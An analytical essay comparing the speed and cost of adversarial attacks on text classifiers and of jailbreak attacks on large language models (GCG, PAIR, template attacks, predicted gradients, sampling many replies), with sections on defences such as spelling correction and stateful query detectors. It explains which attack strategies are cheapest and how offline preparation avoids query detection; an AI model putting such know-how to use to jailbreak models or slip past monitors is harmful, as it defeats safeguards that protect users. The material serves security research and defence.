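The GAN is the method by Zhao and colleagues. Their search would take far more than two queries, so the toolkit either shortened it or counted a whole batch as one query. The GAN's sentences also bear little resemblance to the originals, with an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler and 0.93 for HotFlip. Many of its successes may be sentences with a different sentiment, so its 1.5 seconds per success doesn't show that generators produce usable texts faster.

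### Where the seconds go

FD, the toolkit's version of the gradient attack by Papernot and colleagues, makes only 11 queries per text but takes over three seconds per query. TextFooler takes 0.04 seconds per query against the same victim model. A backward pass can't account for a gap that large, so FD probably spends most of its time searching for replacement words.

The same may be true of the 0.7 seconds for FGSM. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 300 numbers per word, the embedding table takes 60 megabytes. A program that looks up one word at a time on an ordinary processor has to read the whole table from memory for every word, which adds up to about 13 gigabytes for a 216-word review. At 20 gigabytes per second, this takes 0.65 seconds. A graphics card could do the same search in about a millisecond. This estimate is rough because Ren and colleagues don't describe their search, but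 it suggests that better programming could make FGSM hundreds of times faster.

**Software.** Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, also timed TextFooler against BERT on SST-2. Using a different toolkit and a TITAN RTX graphics card, they measured 0.4 seconds per text, compared with the 5.75 measured by Zeng and colleagues. Liong and colleagues counted only successful attacks, which tend to be shorter, but their time per query was also lower, at 0.004 seconds compared with 0.044.

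The order of the attacks by speed changes as well. BERT-Attack was more than twice as fast as TextFooler in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, but in the tests by Liong and colleagues it took 1.0 second, two and a half times as long as TextFooler. A threefold or fourfold difference between two attacks, such as that between the generator and TextBugger, could therefore come from the software alone.

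With one process, the GAN took 0.60 seconds and DeepWordBug took 0.97. With two processes, DeepWordBug's time fell to 0.62 seconds, but the GAN's rose to 2.00, perhaps because its two copies had to share the same hardware or were slow to start.

Averages over a batch also don't show how long an attacker waits for the first text. If a generator writes 100 texts in one batch in 1.4 seconds, the average is 0.014 seconds, but an attacker who needs only one text may wait for much of the 1.4 seconds. A fair comparison would run each method at the batch size that suits it. If TextBugger became four times as fast by processing many reviews in parallel, it would take 0.0125 seconds per text and be faster than the generator.

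The time per text depends heavily on the model under attack. On long reviews, the black-box version of TextBugger took 0.03 seconds per text against fastText, 4.61 against Amazon's online service and 134 against TheySay, another online service, over 4,000 times as long as against fastText. Most of the time against the online services was presumably spent waiting for answers. A trained generator would avoid nearly all of this waiting, but an attacker couldn't train Ren and colleagues' generator against such a service.

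The size of an offline victim also affects the time, but the computation BERT requires explains little of the 8.49 seconds TextBugger took against it. For a 32-word sentence, 150 queries to a model with 100 million parameters take about 1 trillion FLOPs, which a card that sustains 10 trillion per second can finish in 0.1 seconds. The rest of the time must have gone to other work or to running the model much less efficiently.

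**Text length.** Liong and colleagues also attacked BERT on ReClor, which contains multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. The texts were five times as long as those in SST-2, and TextFooler's time rose almost fivefold, from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds. The number of queries less than doubled, so each query must also have taken longer.

Attacks on whole passages take even longer. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports 7 to 29 seconds per text for five attacks on models that answer questions about a passage. The paper's own attack edits only five words by default, but it first ranks every word in the passage by deleting each in turn. It took 10.6 seconds per text on Wikipedia passages and 23.5 on NarrativeQA, which had the longest texts tested.

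TextBugger uses a sentence encoder to check similarity after each edited word. Against fastText, it changed about 11 words in a long review in 0.03 seconds, so each round of testing and checking took less than 3 milliseconds. Ren and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds, which is about 17 milliseconds per round if they timed short reviews, with three edits each, or 5.5 milliseconds if they timed long ones, with nine. The passes through their small CNN account for only a tiny part of this. A slower sentence encoder, or one that processed a single text at a time, would be enough to explain the difference.

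If the timings cover long reviews, the 0.05 seconds is close to the 0.03 seconds reported in *TextBugger*, and the estimate for FGSM's word search also fits. In that case, the generator's figure must come from batches. If the timings cover short reviews, TextBugger took five times as long as it did against fastText.

### Counting only usable texts

With a validity of 94.9%, TextBugger takes 0.062 seconds per usable text, only slightly more than its 0.059 seconds per success. At a validity of 75%, the generator's time would rise from 0.016 to 0.021 seconds, still about a third of TextBugger's.

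However, the 75% comes from texts the generator wrote from scratch, while the 87.1% success rate, and probably the 0.014 seconds, come from rewriting existing reviews. Of all texts written from scratch, 65% to 75% are usable. If writing one also takes 0.014 seconds, the time per usable text is 0.019 to 0.021 seconds, or possibly slightly less, because writing from scratch doesn't require the encoder.

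Even with a considerable drop in quality, the generator would take less time per usable text than TextBugger, as long as more than about 26% of its successful rewrites kept their class. But without the discriminators, only 9% to 15% of the generator's short reviews were usable. At the same speed, a usable text would then take 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, longer than with TextBugger. FGSM's time per usable text is unknown because neither Ren and colleagues nor *TextBugger* reports human judgements of its output.

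### The break-even number

An attacker who trains a generator starts with a debt of an hour or more and pays it back a fraction of a second at a time. Let *T* be the training time, *c*(gen) the generator's time per text and *c*(rival) the time per text of an attack that needs no training. For *N* texts, the two methods take equally long when

*T* + *N* · *c*(gen) = *N* · *c*(rival)

Solving for *N* gives the break-even number:

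*N* = *T* ÷ (*c*(rival) − *c*(gen))

With one hour of training, the generator breaks even with FGSM after 3,600 ÷ (0.7 − 0.014), or about 5,200 texts, and with TextBugger after 3,600 ÷ (0.05 − 0.014), or 100,000 texts. With the three hours of training for long reviews, these numbers rise to about 15,700 and 300,000. The next table gives the total time for different numbers of texts, including one hour of training for the generator.

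| Number of texts | FGSM | TextBugger | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 50 seconds | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 1.9 hours | 8 minutes | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 19 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 8 days | 14 hours | 4.9 hours |

Including training time, the generator averages 0.37 seconds per text over 10,000 texts, more than seven times as long as TextBugger. Over a million texts, the number that Ren and colleagues generated to test diversity, it averages 0.018 seconds per text.

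The break-even number is very sensitive to the competing method's speed, because it depends on the difference between two small times. The next table keeps the generator at 0.014 seconds and changes only the competing method. The timings come from different victim models and texts, so the table shows how much the break-even number can vary, not what a particular attacker should expect.

| Rival | Time per text | Break-even, 1 hour of training | Break-even, 3 hours of training |
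|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM against a CNN | 0.7 s | 5,200 | 15,700 |
| TextBugger against a CNN | 0.05 s | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| FGPM against a CNN, news items | 0.04 s | 138,000 | 415,000 |
| TextBugger against fastText, long reviews | 0.03 s | 225,000 | 675,000 |
| TextBugger against fastText, short reviews | 0.01 s | never | never |
| TextBugger at 200 texts per second | 0.005 s | never | never |

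If the other method takes no longer per text than the generator, the generator never makes up for its training time, however many texts it produces.

A generator makes up for its training time over fewer texts when the alternative attack is slower. If a generator for BERT also took an hour to train and 0.014 seconds per text, its total time would fall below TextFooler's after about 630 texts by Zeng and colleagues' timing, or about 9,300 by Liong and colleagues' timing. Compared with an attack that takes 23.5 seconds per passage, it would need 153 texts. These figures are optimistic because training against BERT would take longer than training against a small CNN, since every training step includes a forward and a backward pass through the victim.

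Counting only successful texts changes the result most for FGSM. Based on the time per success on short reviews, the generator breaks even after about 1,300 successful texts compared with FGSM and 84,000 compared with TextBugger. If 75% of the generator's texts are valid, it breaks even with TextBugger after about 89,000 usable texts. The differences in success rate and validity therefore matter much less here than the uncertainty about TextBugger's speed.

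TextBugger would also run out of original reviews long before it made 100,000 or 300,000 adversarial texts, because it normally makes one from each review and the two sets contain only 10,662 short and 50,000 long reviews. An attacker with no other source of reviews would then train a generator mainly to get enough texts, and only secondarily to save time on each one.

### What belongs in the training time

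The training times of one and three hours probably each cover a single run. Ren and colleagues trained the generator with several values of φ, the weight of the loss for misleading the victim model. Trying five values at an hour each would take five hours and raise the break-even point against TextBugger from 100,000 to 500,000 texts. People would also need time to check the quality of each version.

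Making the training texts can take longer than training the generator. Using TextFooler against BERT to make CT-GAT's 1.5 million training texts would take about seven days at 0.4 seconds per text, or 100 days at 5.75 seconds. However fast the generator was, it would then have to write at least another 1.5 million texts before it saved any time over using TextFooler directly. If somebody has already shared the training texts, the attacker only needs time to download them and train the generator.

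Na and colleagues needed only about 200,000 ordinary labelled texts for Q-FAKER. But Q-FAKER takes hundreds of gradient steps for each new text, so needing little preparation doesn't help it become faster overall than a quick substitution attack.

### Training again when the victim changes

If updates to the victim force the attacker to train the generator *k* times in total, the break-even number becomes

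*N* = *k* · *T* ÷ (*c*(rival) − *c*(gen))

Each version of the generator therefore has to produce enough texts to save more time than its training takes. If the victim changes every week and training takes an hour, the attacker has to generate 100,000 texts a week, or about 14,300 a day, before the generator saves time compared with TextBugger. An attacker who needs 20,000 a week would spend about 65 minutes with the generator, including training, and 17 minutes with TextBugger. FGSM would take almost four hours, so the generator would still be worth training if FGSM were the only alternative.

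Ren and colleagues first trained the VAE to write reviews, then trained it to mislead the victim. The first stage doesn't depend on the victim, so an attacker could keep its result and repeat only the second stage in each new training run. They don't report how the hour was divided between the stages. If each took half, every update after the first would need 30 minutes of training, and the break-even against TextBugger would fall to 50,000 texts per update.

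Keeping the old generator can be slower than retraining it. After Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on some of the generated reviews, fewer than one in ten of the remaining ones still misled it. At that rate, each success would take more than 0.14 seconds, over twice as long as with TextBugger if TextBugger worked as well as before. Updating the classifier without such reviews might lower the generator's success rate less, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this.

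Generators that don't depend on a particular victim may not need retraining when the victim changes. Na and colleagues compared success rates against BERT with those against other language models for the same tasks, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Q-FAKER's rates mostly stayed about the same or rose, while CT-GAT's fell on every other model. The comparison didn't include updated versions of one victim or models trained to resist Q-FAKER's texts.

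## The same trade-off on large language models

Most of the attacks timed so far mislead classifiers with around 100 million parameters or fewer. Large language models have billions, and attackers usually try to jailbreak them. By the 2*NL* rule, a forward pass over a 100-token prompt takes 1.6 trillion FLOPs for a model with 8 billion parameters, 80 times as many as for a classifier the size of BERT.

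This changes which part of a gradient attack is slow. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, comparing the gradient at one position with every token takes about 1 billion FLOPs. Such comparisons accounted for most of the arithmetic in attacks on a small CNN, but here they take less than a thousandth of the arithmetic in a forward pass.

The slow part is now checking candidates. The standard gradient search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores token swaps much as HotFlip does. The attack uses these scores only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the victim model on a sample of shortlisted swaps and keeps the best one. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the search in one step as

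(128 + 3) · 2*NL*

where 128 is the number of candidates checked and 3 is the cost of the gradient in forward passes. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, this comes to 210 trillion FLOPs, of which the gradient takes just over 2%.

### Predicting the gradient

Attacks that stay in embedding space have no candidates to check, so the gradient is nearly all of their cost. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced its backward pass with a linear formula. Let *S*(*x*) be the victim's score for the output the attacker wants, and *h*(*x*) the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for each token partway through its layers. The formula is

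∇*S*(*x*) ≈ *A* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

and the attack then takes an ordinary FGSM step with the predicted gradient.

To find *A* and *b*, Ciosek and colleagues ran full forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts and recorded the hidden state and the true gradient at every token. They also took several FGSM steps from each prompt and added those points to the data, so that it would include states like those that arise during an attack. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, then gives *A* and *b* directly. They scaled every gradient to the same length, because FGSM uses only the signs of its components.

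A toy example shows how a linear formula can work. Suppose a network with one input *x* has the outputs cos *x* and sin *x*. Their derivatives are −sin *x* and cos *x*. Each derivative is one of the outputs, up to a sign, so computing it requires no backward pass.

Ciosek and colleagues also give a more general argument, based on infinitely wide networks with random parameters. If the hidden state *H* and the gradient *G* jointly follow a normal distribution, the best guess of *G* from *H* is linear:

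E[*G* | *H*] = μ(*G*) + Σ(*GH*) · Σ(*HH*)⁻¹ · (*H* − μ(*H*))

μ is a mean and Σ is a covariance. With an idealised embedding layer made of sines and cosines, the coefficients are the same for every input. But this result describes an average over randomly initialised networks, and an attacker needs the gradient of one trained network, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

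They used three open models and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and kept only the requests that each model refused without an attack. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, FGSM's speed rose from 5.1 to 60.5 perturbations per second. Its success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. The "532% increase in throughput" in the paper's abstract is this rise in successes per second. The table also includes PGD, which here repeats the gradient step ten times.

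| Model | Steps | Success, exact gradient | Success, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 24.5% | 11.6% | 1.55 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 72.1% | 18.7% | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 49.3% | 15.4% | 0.36 | 0.75 |

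Taking ten steps instead of one roughly triples the success rate with the exact gradient. The extra steps help little with the predicted gradient, and on Qwen3-4B they lower the success rate. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors in the predicted gradient build up from step to step.

Successes per second is the right measure only for someone with an unlimited supply of requests. On a fixed set of 1,000 requests to Qwen2.5-3B, the exact ten-step attack would take about 26 minutes and succeed on 721, while the predicted one-step attack would take 14 seconds and succeed on 116.

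Skipping the backward pass explains only part of the twelvefold speedup on Qwen3-4B. An exact FGSM step takes as much compute as two or three forward passes in total, so skipping the backward pass alone would make it two or three times as fast. Ciosek and colleagues also stop the forward pass at the layer that supplies the hidden state. If that layer were halfway up, the combined speedup would be four- to sixfold. The rest may come from the exact version running less efficiently, since it also has to process the desired output and keep intermediate results in memory for the backward pass.

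On JailbreakBench, a second collection of requests, one-step attacks with the predicted gradient never succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B. With the exact gradient, the success rates were only 4% and 6%, with confidence intervals that reach down to zero, so the drop was small. Mixing in 10% of the exact gradient restored the 6% on Llama-2-7B, and a larger share added almost nothing. FGSM seems to need only a certain number of correct signs. The mixture is useful for diagnosis but saves no time, because the exact part still requires a backward pass.

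All these successes come from changing embeddings, not from producing usable text, so they help only a developer who can feed vectors directly into the model they want to test or train. The timings cover only generating the perturbation, not waiting for the model's reply and judging whether it is harmful.

### When the predictor pays for its training

Ciosek and colleagues put the break-even number at 1,280 to 2,113 attempts for one configuration of FGM, a variant of FGSM that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. Ren and colleagues' generator needed about 100,000 texts to break even with TextBugger. The predictor needs far fewer because it trains quickly and each use saves more time. At the published FGM speeds, prediction saves 0.11 to 0.18 seconds per attempt, depending on the model, so training would have taken roughly two and a half to six minutes.

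That range compares equal numbers of attempts, but the predicted gradient succeeds less often. On Llama-2-7B, it lowers FGM's success rate from 10.0% to 2.1%, so successes per second rise only from 0.74 to 1.01. If training the predictor takes five minutes, the time saved makes up for it after about 830 successes, or some 40,000 attempts at 2.1%. On Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives about 190 successes, or 4,500 attempts.

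A few minutes of training also leaves no time for tuning. Ciosek and colleagues searched a grid of over 150 combinations of hidden layer, number of extra training steps and weighting. At five minutes each, these would take 13 hours, though some could share recorded gradients. A new victim model or objective may require training and tuning again.

### Real tokens bring the checks back

Ciosek and colleagues then used predicted gradients in GCG, which does produce text. They used the predictions only to shortlist candidate swaps, and still chose among them with exact forward passes. Success rates on HarmBench therefore hardly changed. They went from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 5.0% to 4.4% on Qwen3-4B.

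The gain in speed was also much smaller, at 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. This range is rough because the rates, such as 0.1 and 0.3, were rounded to one decimal place. For Qwen2.5-3B, dividing successes per second by the success rate gives a more precise estimate of about twice the speed.

Checking candidates limits the gain. If removing part of an attack's work makes it *s* times as fast, the remaining work took 1/*s* of the original time. A gain of 1.5 to 3 means that between a third and two thirds of each step's time went into work that prediction doesn't remove, mostly these checks. In the one-step embedding attack on Qwen3-4B, that share was about a twelfth.

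Judging by FLOPs, though, the gain should have been even smaller. Ciosek and colleagues shortlist 64 tokens per position, but they describe the number of swaps they check only as the default batch size. If they check 64 swaps, that takes 64 forward passes, while the exact gradient takes the equivalent of two or three, so removing the gradient entirely would make a step at most 5% faster. The measured gain therefore suggests that the gradient took up a far larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. One possible reason is that a graphics card can check many candidates in one efficient batch, while the gradient computation handles a single prompt. This is a guess, because Ciosek and colleagues don't break down the time.

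Learned prompt generators move more of the search into training than gradient prediction does. Once trained, the generator in *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) takes one to two seconds per prompt, compared with 20 minutes to several hours for earlier searches. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) also moves this work into training and reports 0.041 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for an earlier generator and 367 seconds for GCG.

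### Three attacks on one compute scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two attacks that need no gradients. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and JailBroken wraps the request in ready-made templates. They tested ten models, allowed each attack ten steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. After each step, a judge model with 8 billion parameters classified the reply as harmful or harmless. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of FLOPs, needed for half of the 200 HarmBench requests to succeed.

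| Victim model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| … after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| … after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| … after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
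| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG takes the most computation in every row where it reaches 50%, and templates take the least. GCG was also the slowest, taking 3 to 10 hours of graphics-card time for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request, while the other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds.

More training didn't always make a model harder to attack. Tulu 3 was most resistant after training on example answers, and both later stages made it easier to break. After safety training, templates needed slightly more computation to break Qwen3 4B, but GCG's success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which were in natural language, whereas GCG finds unnatural token sequences. The safety-trained model's protection was also uneven, with templates needing about five times as much computation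 for some kinds of harm as for others.

The totals look too low. Even with the shortest average lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, their formulas give about 199 trillion FLOPs for a single GCG step against Tulu 3 and 32 trillion for a single template. The table lists 59.3 trillion and 9.2 trillion, although no attack can use fewer FLOPs than one step. Both numbers are about 3.4 times too small, so the ratio between the two attacks is almost unchanged.

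The comparison of model sizes has a different problem, which is that it includes the judge's computation. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. But the judge reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt, which takes 32 trillion FLOPs whatever the victim's size, while the 7-billion-parameter model's own reply takes only about 3.5 trillion. The judge accounts for about 90% of the computation in a template attack, so a victim 14 times as large adds only about 10% to each attempt.

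Most of the 2.8-fold increase must therefore come from needing about 2.5 times as many attempts. For GCG, each step takes nearly five times as much computation against the larger model, and the attack needs about four times as many steps. If the attacker could recognise a successful reply without running a judge model, the increases would be roughly 35-fold for templates and almost 60-fold for GCG. Larger models would still resist GCG better than templates, but the gap would be much narrower than the one between 20-fold and 2.8-fold.

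An attacker can also search on a small model and use the result on a large one. Prompts that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3 8B. Each search step on the small model takes a sixteenth of the arithmetic needed on the large one. However, the success rate soon levelled off as the search continued. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent, because an 8-billion-parameter model is listed in the set-up as the one used for the search. If that is correct, the attack didn't save any computation.

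### Sampling more replies

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can bring a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If the chance of a harmful answer is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2%, this is 2% for one reply and 84% for 92 replies. Generating 92 replies of 256 tokens takes as much computation as one GCG step, according to *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). Across the five attacks studied, the number of replies equivalent to one step ranged from 35 to 392. Yet the usual procedure uses almost all its computation on the search and then generates a single reply, which takes less than 0.01% of the FLOPs for GCG.

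Beyer and colleagues stored the prompt from every step of each attack, sampled many replies to it and had a judge model score them. This let them compare different ways of dividing the same amount of computation between search and sampling without rerunning the search. They used 100 HarmBench requests and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had additional defences. Shifting computation from search to sampling let attacks reach the same success rate with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs. At equal FLOPs, it raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

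Their results for Llama 3.1 8B illustrate this. In the cost column, one reply is one unit and a GCG step is 92 units.

| Search steps | Replies sampled | Cost in replies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 50 | 510 | 46% |
| 250 | 1 | about 23,000 | 37% |
| 250 | 50 | about 23,000 | 79% |

Sampling fifty replies after five search steps succeeds more often than sampling one reply after 250 steps, and takes about a forty-fifth of the computation. Sampling fifty replies to the unaltered request succeeds just as often, although those runs may have used more randomness than the others. Search still matters for the hardest requests, because sampling 1,000 replies without it reaches a success rate of only 65%.

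Beyer and colleagues also examined why the search contributes so little. Of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts as they ran. The others seemed to succeed largely through repeated attempts. GCG's steps made refusals rarer but hardly increased the harmfulness of the answers that weren't refusals.

The number of replies can reverse a comparison between models. After 250 GCG steps, with one reply, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer in 20% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 37%, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 replies, the figures were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. A success rate for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without the number of replies.

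Each additional sample also gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. If it did so for one harmless reply in 1,000, it would report at least one false success in 63% of sets of 1,000 such replies. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge with a low rate of false alarms and checked part of the data against human labels, but some risk remains.

Their compute budget covers only search and sampling, but judging the replies also takes computation. A judge like the one Ehghaghi and colleagues used would take about eight times as much arithmetic as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write 256 tokens. Including this for every reply would reduce the 45-fold saving in the example to about 25-fold.

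Using fewer FLOPs saves time only if the attacker generates replies in batches. To write one token, a graphics card has to read all the model's parameters from memory. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes 8 milliseconds to read at 2 terabytes per second. A 256-token reply therefore takes about two seconds. Fifty replies written one after another would take 100 seconds, but a batch of fifty can share each reading of the parameters and may take little longer than a single reply.

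## What speed changes for attacks at scale and for defence

Ren and colleagues argue that a trained generator can cause disruption on a large scale, whereas methods that edit existing texts can't, because they need too many labelled originals. But fast generation makes a mass attack practical only if generation is the slow step, source texts are scarce, and the generated texts mislead the real system and get past its filters.

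### Waiting for the service

In *TextBugger*, Li and colleagues timed their black-box attack on long film reviews in 2018. They targeted nine online services and Facebook's fastText, which they ran on their own server. The table shows six of these ten targets, and its last column assumes that the attacker works on one text at a time.

| Target | Success rate | Time per text | Texts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
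| fastText (local) | 85.4% | 0.03 s | 2.9 million |
| Amazon | 100% | 4.61 s | 18,700 |
| Microsoft | 100% | 23 s | 3,800 |
| Google | 70.1% | 33 s | 2,600 |
| IBM | 97.1% | 99 s | 870 |
| TheySay | 94.3% | 134 s | 640 |

Most of the difference comes from how long each query takes. Against Amazon's service, the attack changed two or three words per review. With about 32 queries for ranking and five to test candidate edits for each changed word, that makes roughly 45 queries per review, each taking about 0.1 seconds. The same estimate gives nearly two seconds per query for TheySay and less than a thousandth of a second for fastText. The online services may respond faster today, but every query still has to cross a network, and the attacker needs some of the results before choosing the next edit.

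A rate limit can add more time than the network does. One detector in the study by Becker and colleagues has a limit of 60 requests a minute. At that rate, a search that makes 45 queries per text would take 52 days for 100,000 texts. A generator would need 28 hours for the same number if the attacker checked each text once. Without the checks, it would need only the 23 minutes it takes to write the texts, plus training time. Query fees also grow with the number of requests. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per 1,000 requests, the search would cost $4,500 and the single checks $100.

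So avoiding queries saves far more time than generating text quickly, and a generator isn't the only way to avoid them. To train Ren and colleagues' generator, an attacker would have to use a stand-in model, because an online service doesn't provide the gradients. TextBugger can also run against a stand-in without contacting the service, and for 100,000 texts it takes about as long as the generator, including the generator's training.

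Publishing adversarial texts may take longer than generating them by any of these methods. If a review site let each account post ten reviews a day, an attacker with 100 accounts would need 100 days to post 100,000 reviews.

### How scarce source texts are

An attacker can target larger collections of text than the small review collections that Ren and colleagues used. For *TCAB* (2022), Asthana, Xie and colleagues ran twelve attacks from public toolkits against three language models trained on six collections of tweets, film reviews and online comments. The largest collection holds 1.8 million comments from news sites. They attacked only texts from the test sets and still obtained 1.5 million successful adversarial texts.

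Many of the 1.5 million texts are variants of the same original. With twelve attacks and three victim models, one original can yield up to 36 texts, so there must be at least 42,000 originals. Many texts also no longer mean the same as their original. When crowd workers judged a sample, about 51% of the texts from the sentiment collections and 81% of those from the abuse collections kept their original label. At those rates, roughly 900,000 texts would be usable, still enough for a mass attack by most standards.

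Labels are also easier to get than Ren and colleagues suggest. Many review sites publish a star rating with every review, and spammers already know their own messages are spam. A shortage of labelled texts matters most when the attacker needs many different texts on a narrow subject. Generating texts from scratch helps in that case, as long as they differ enough from one another.

### Texts made for one model and sent to another

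An attacker who uses a stand-in model depends on transfer, meaning that texts made to fool the stand-in also fool the target. In *TextBugger*, Li and colleagues made adversarial texts for each of three small classifiers (logistic regression, a CNN and an LSTM) and tested them on the other two and on several services. The last column of the table is one divided by the transfer rate.

| Texts | Transfer rate | Texts sent per success |
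|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 14.5–31.4% | 3.2–6.9 |
| Short film reviews | 16.5–39.5% | 2.5–6.1 |
| Toxic comments | 21.5–54.3% | 1.8–4.7 |

The services also misjudge some unaltered texts, which could inflate these rates. One of the transfer rates against Microsoft's service is 17.7%, but the service got 32.5% of unaltered short reviews wrong, so Li and colleagues probably left the misjudged texts out.

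At transfer rates of 15% to 40%, an attacker who wants 100,000 successes must send between 250,000 and 670,000 texts. At the speeds Ren and colleagues reported, TextBugger would take 3.5 to 9.3 hours to produce them, and the generator would take 1 to 2.6 hours plus training. This assumes the generator's texts transfer equally well, which Ren and colleagues didn't test. The generator saves a few hours at most, and with either method the attacker must send at least 150,000 texts that fail.

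Low transfer rates are a bigger problem for an attacker who needs one particular message to get through. For a 95% chance that at least one version succeeds, the attacker needs 6 versions at a transfer rate of 40% and 19 at 15%, by the same formula as for sampling several replies from a language model. The real numbers are probably higher, because versions of the same message tend to succeed or fail together.

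Moraffah and Liu (2024) provide some direct evidence on generators that receive no feedback from the victim model. In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, they compared two such paraphrase generators with their own attack, which uses feedback. It turns a text into a vector, decodes several slightly shifted versions of the vector into new texts, queries the victim with each and moves towards the versions that lower the victim's confidence. On long film reviews, this attack misled BERT in 62.2% of cases, compared with 35.1% and 38.2% for the two generators without feedback.

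A blind generator therefore needs about 2.7 texts per success, while the guided attack needs 1.6. If the attacker doesn't mind the failures, sending one more text takes far less effort than running a search with many queries. But the blind paraphrases were less similar to the originals, with average sentence-encoder scores of 0.39 and 0.44 compared with 0.65, so fewer of them may be usable.

### Spelling correction

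The simplest filter corrects the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's output through a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker. On long film reviews, the attack's success rate against five targets fell from 70–100% to 21–32%. Against Amazon's service, it fell from 100% to 20.8%, so the attacker would need almost five texts per success instead of one.

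Spelling correction helped less on toxic comments, where the attack success rate against Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker also corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can use more of those. A spelling checker also has little to correct when a generator writes ordinary words.

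### Detecting the search

Another defence looks for the attack while it is running. A search sends the victim model many nearly identical texts, such as versions of a review that each lack one word. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea of keeping a history of queries and raising an alarm when new ones resemble earlier ones too closely. The paper also describes how an attacker can disguise the queries.

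According to *Blacklight* (2020), the first detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker could continue from other accounts. Blacklight instead reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and compares them with those of queries from all users.

Comparing queries one by one can also flag harmless users, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) give the example of a surveillance camera that submits nearly identical pictures all day. They therefore added a check for a pattern over time in the victim's class probabilities. Attacks produce such a pattern because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, while a harmless series should not. The combined detector found up to 100% of the attacks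 and raised false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

These tests used images, so the rates for text could be quite different. People also submit similar texts for good reasons, such as checking several drafts of the same letter. A 6% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 series of queries were an attack, the detector would flag about 60 harmless series for every real attack.

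A detector that looks for suspicious queries can't detect a search that sends none to the platform. This is probably the strongest argument for preparing texts offline, and it applies equally to TextBugger attacks on a stand-in model and to trained generators. The platform can still compare published texts, which might reveal near-duplicates from a generator.

### Detecting replaced words

RTD-Guard, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, presented in March, examines each text separately. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose developers trained it to recognise words that another model had swapped into a sentence. Zhu and colleagues noticed that this is close to what a substitution attack does, so they used ELECTRA without any further training. The detector works as follows:

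1. ELECTRA estimates for every token how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. The program hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the victim with the original text and with the version that has the hidden tokens.
4. It raises an alarm if the victim's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3.

Hiding a few odd words in a normal text usually changes little, because those words are often names or rare terms, but in an adversarial text they are likely to have caused the error.

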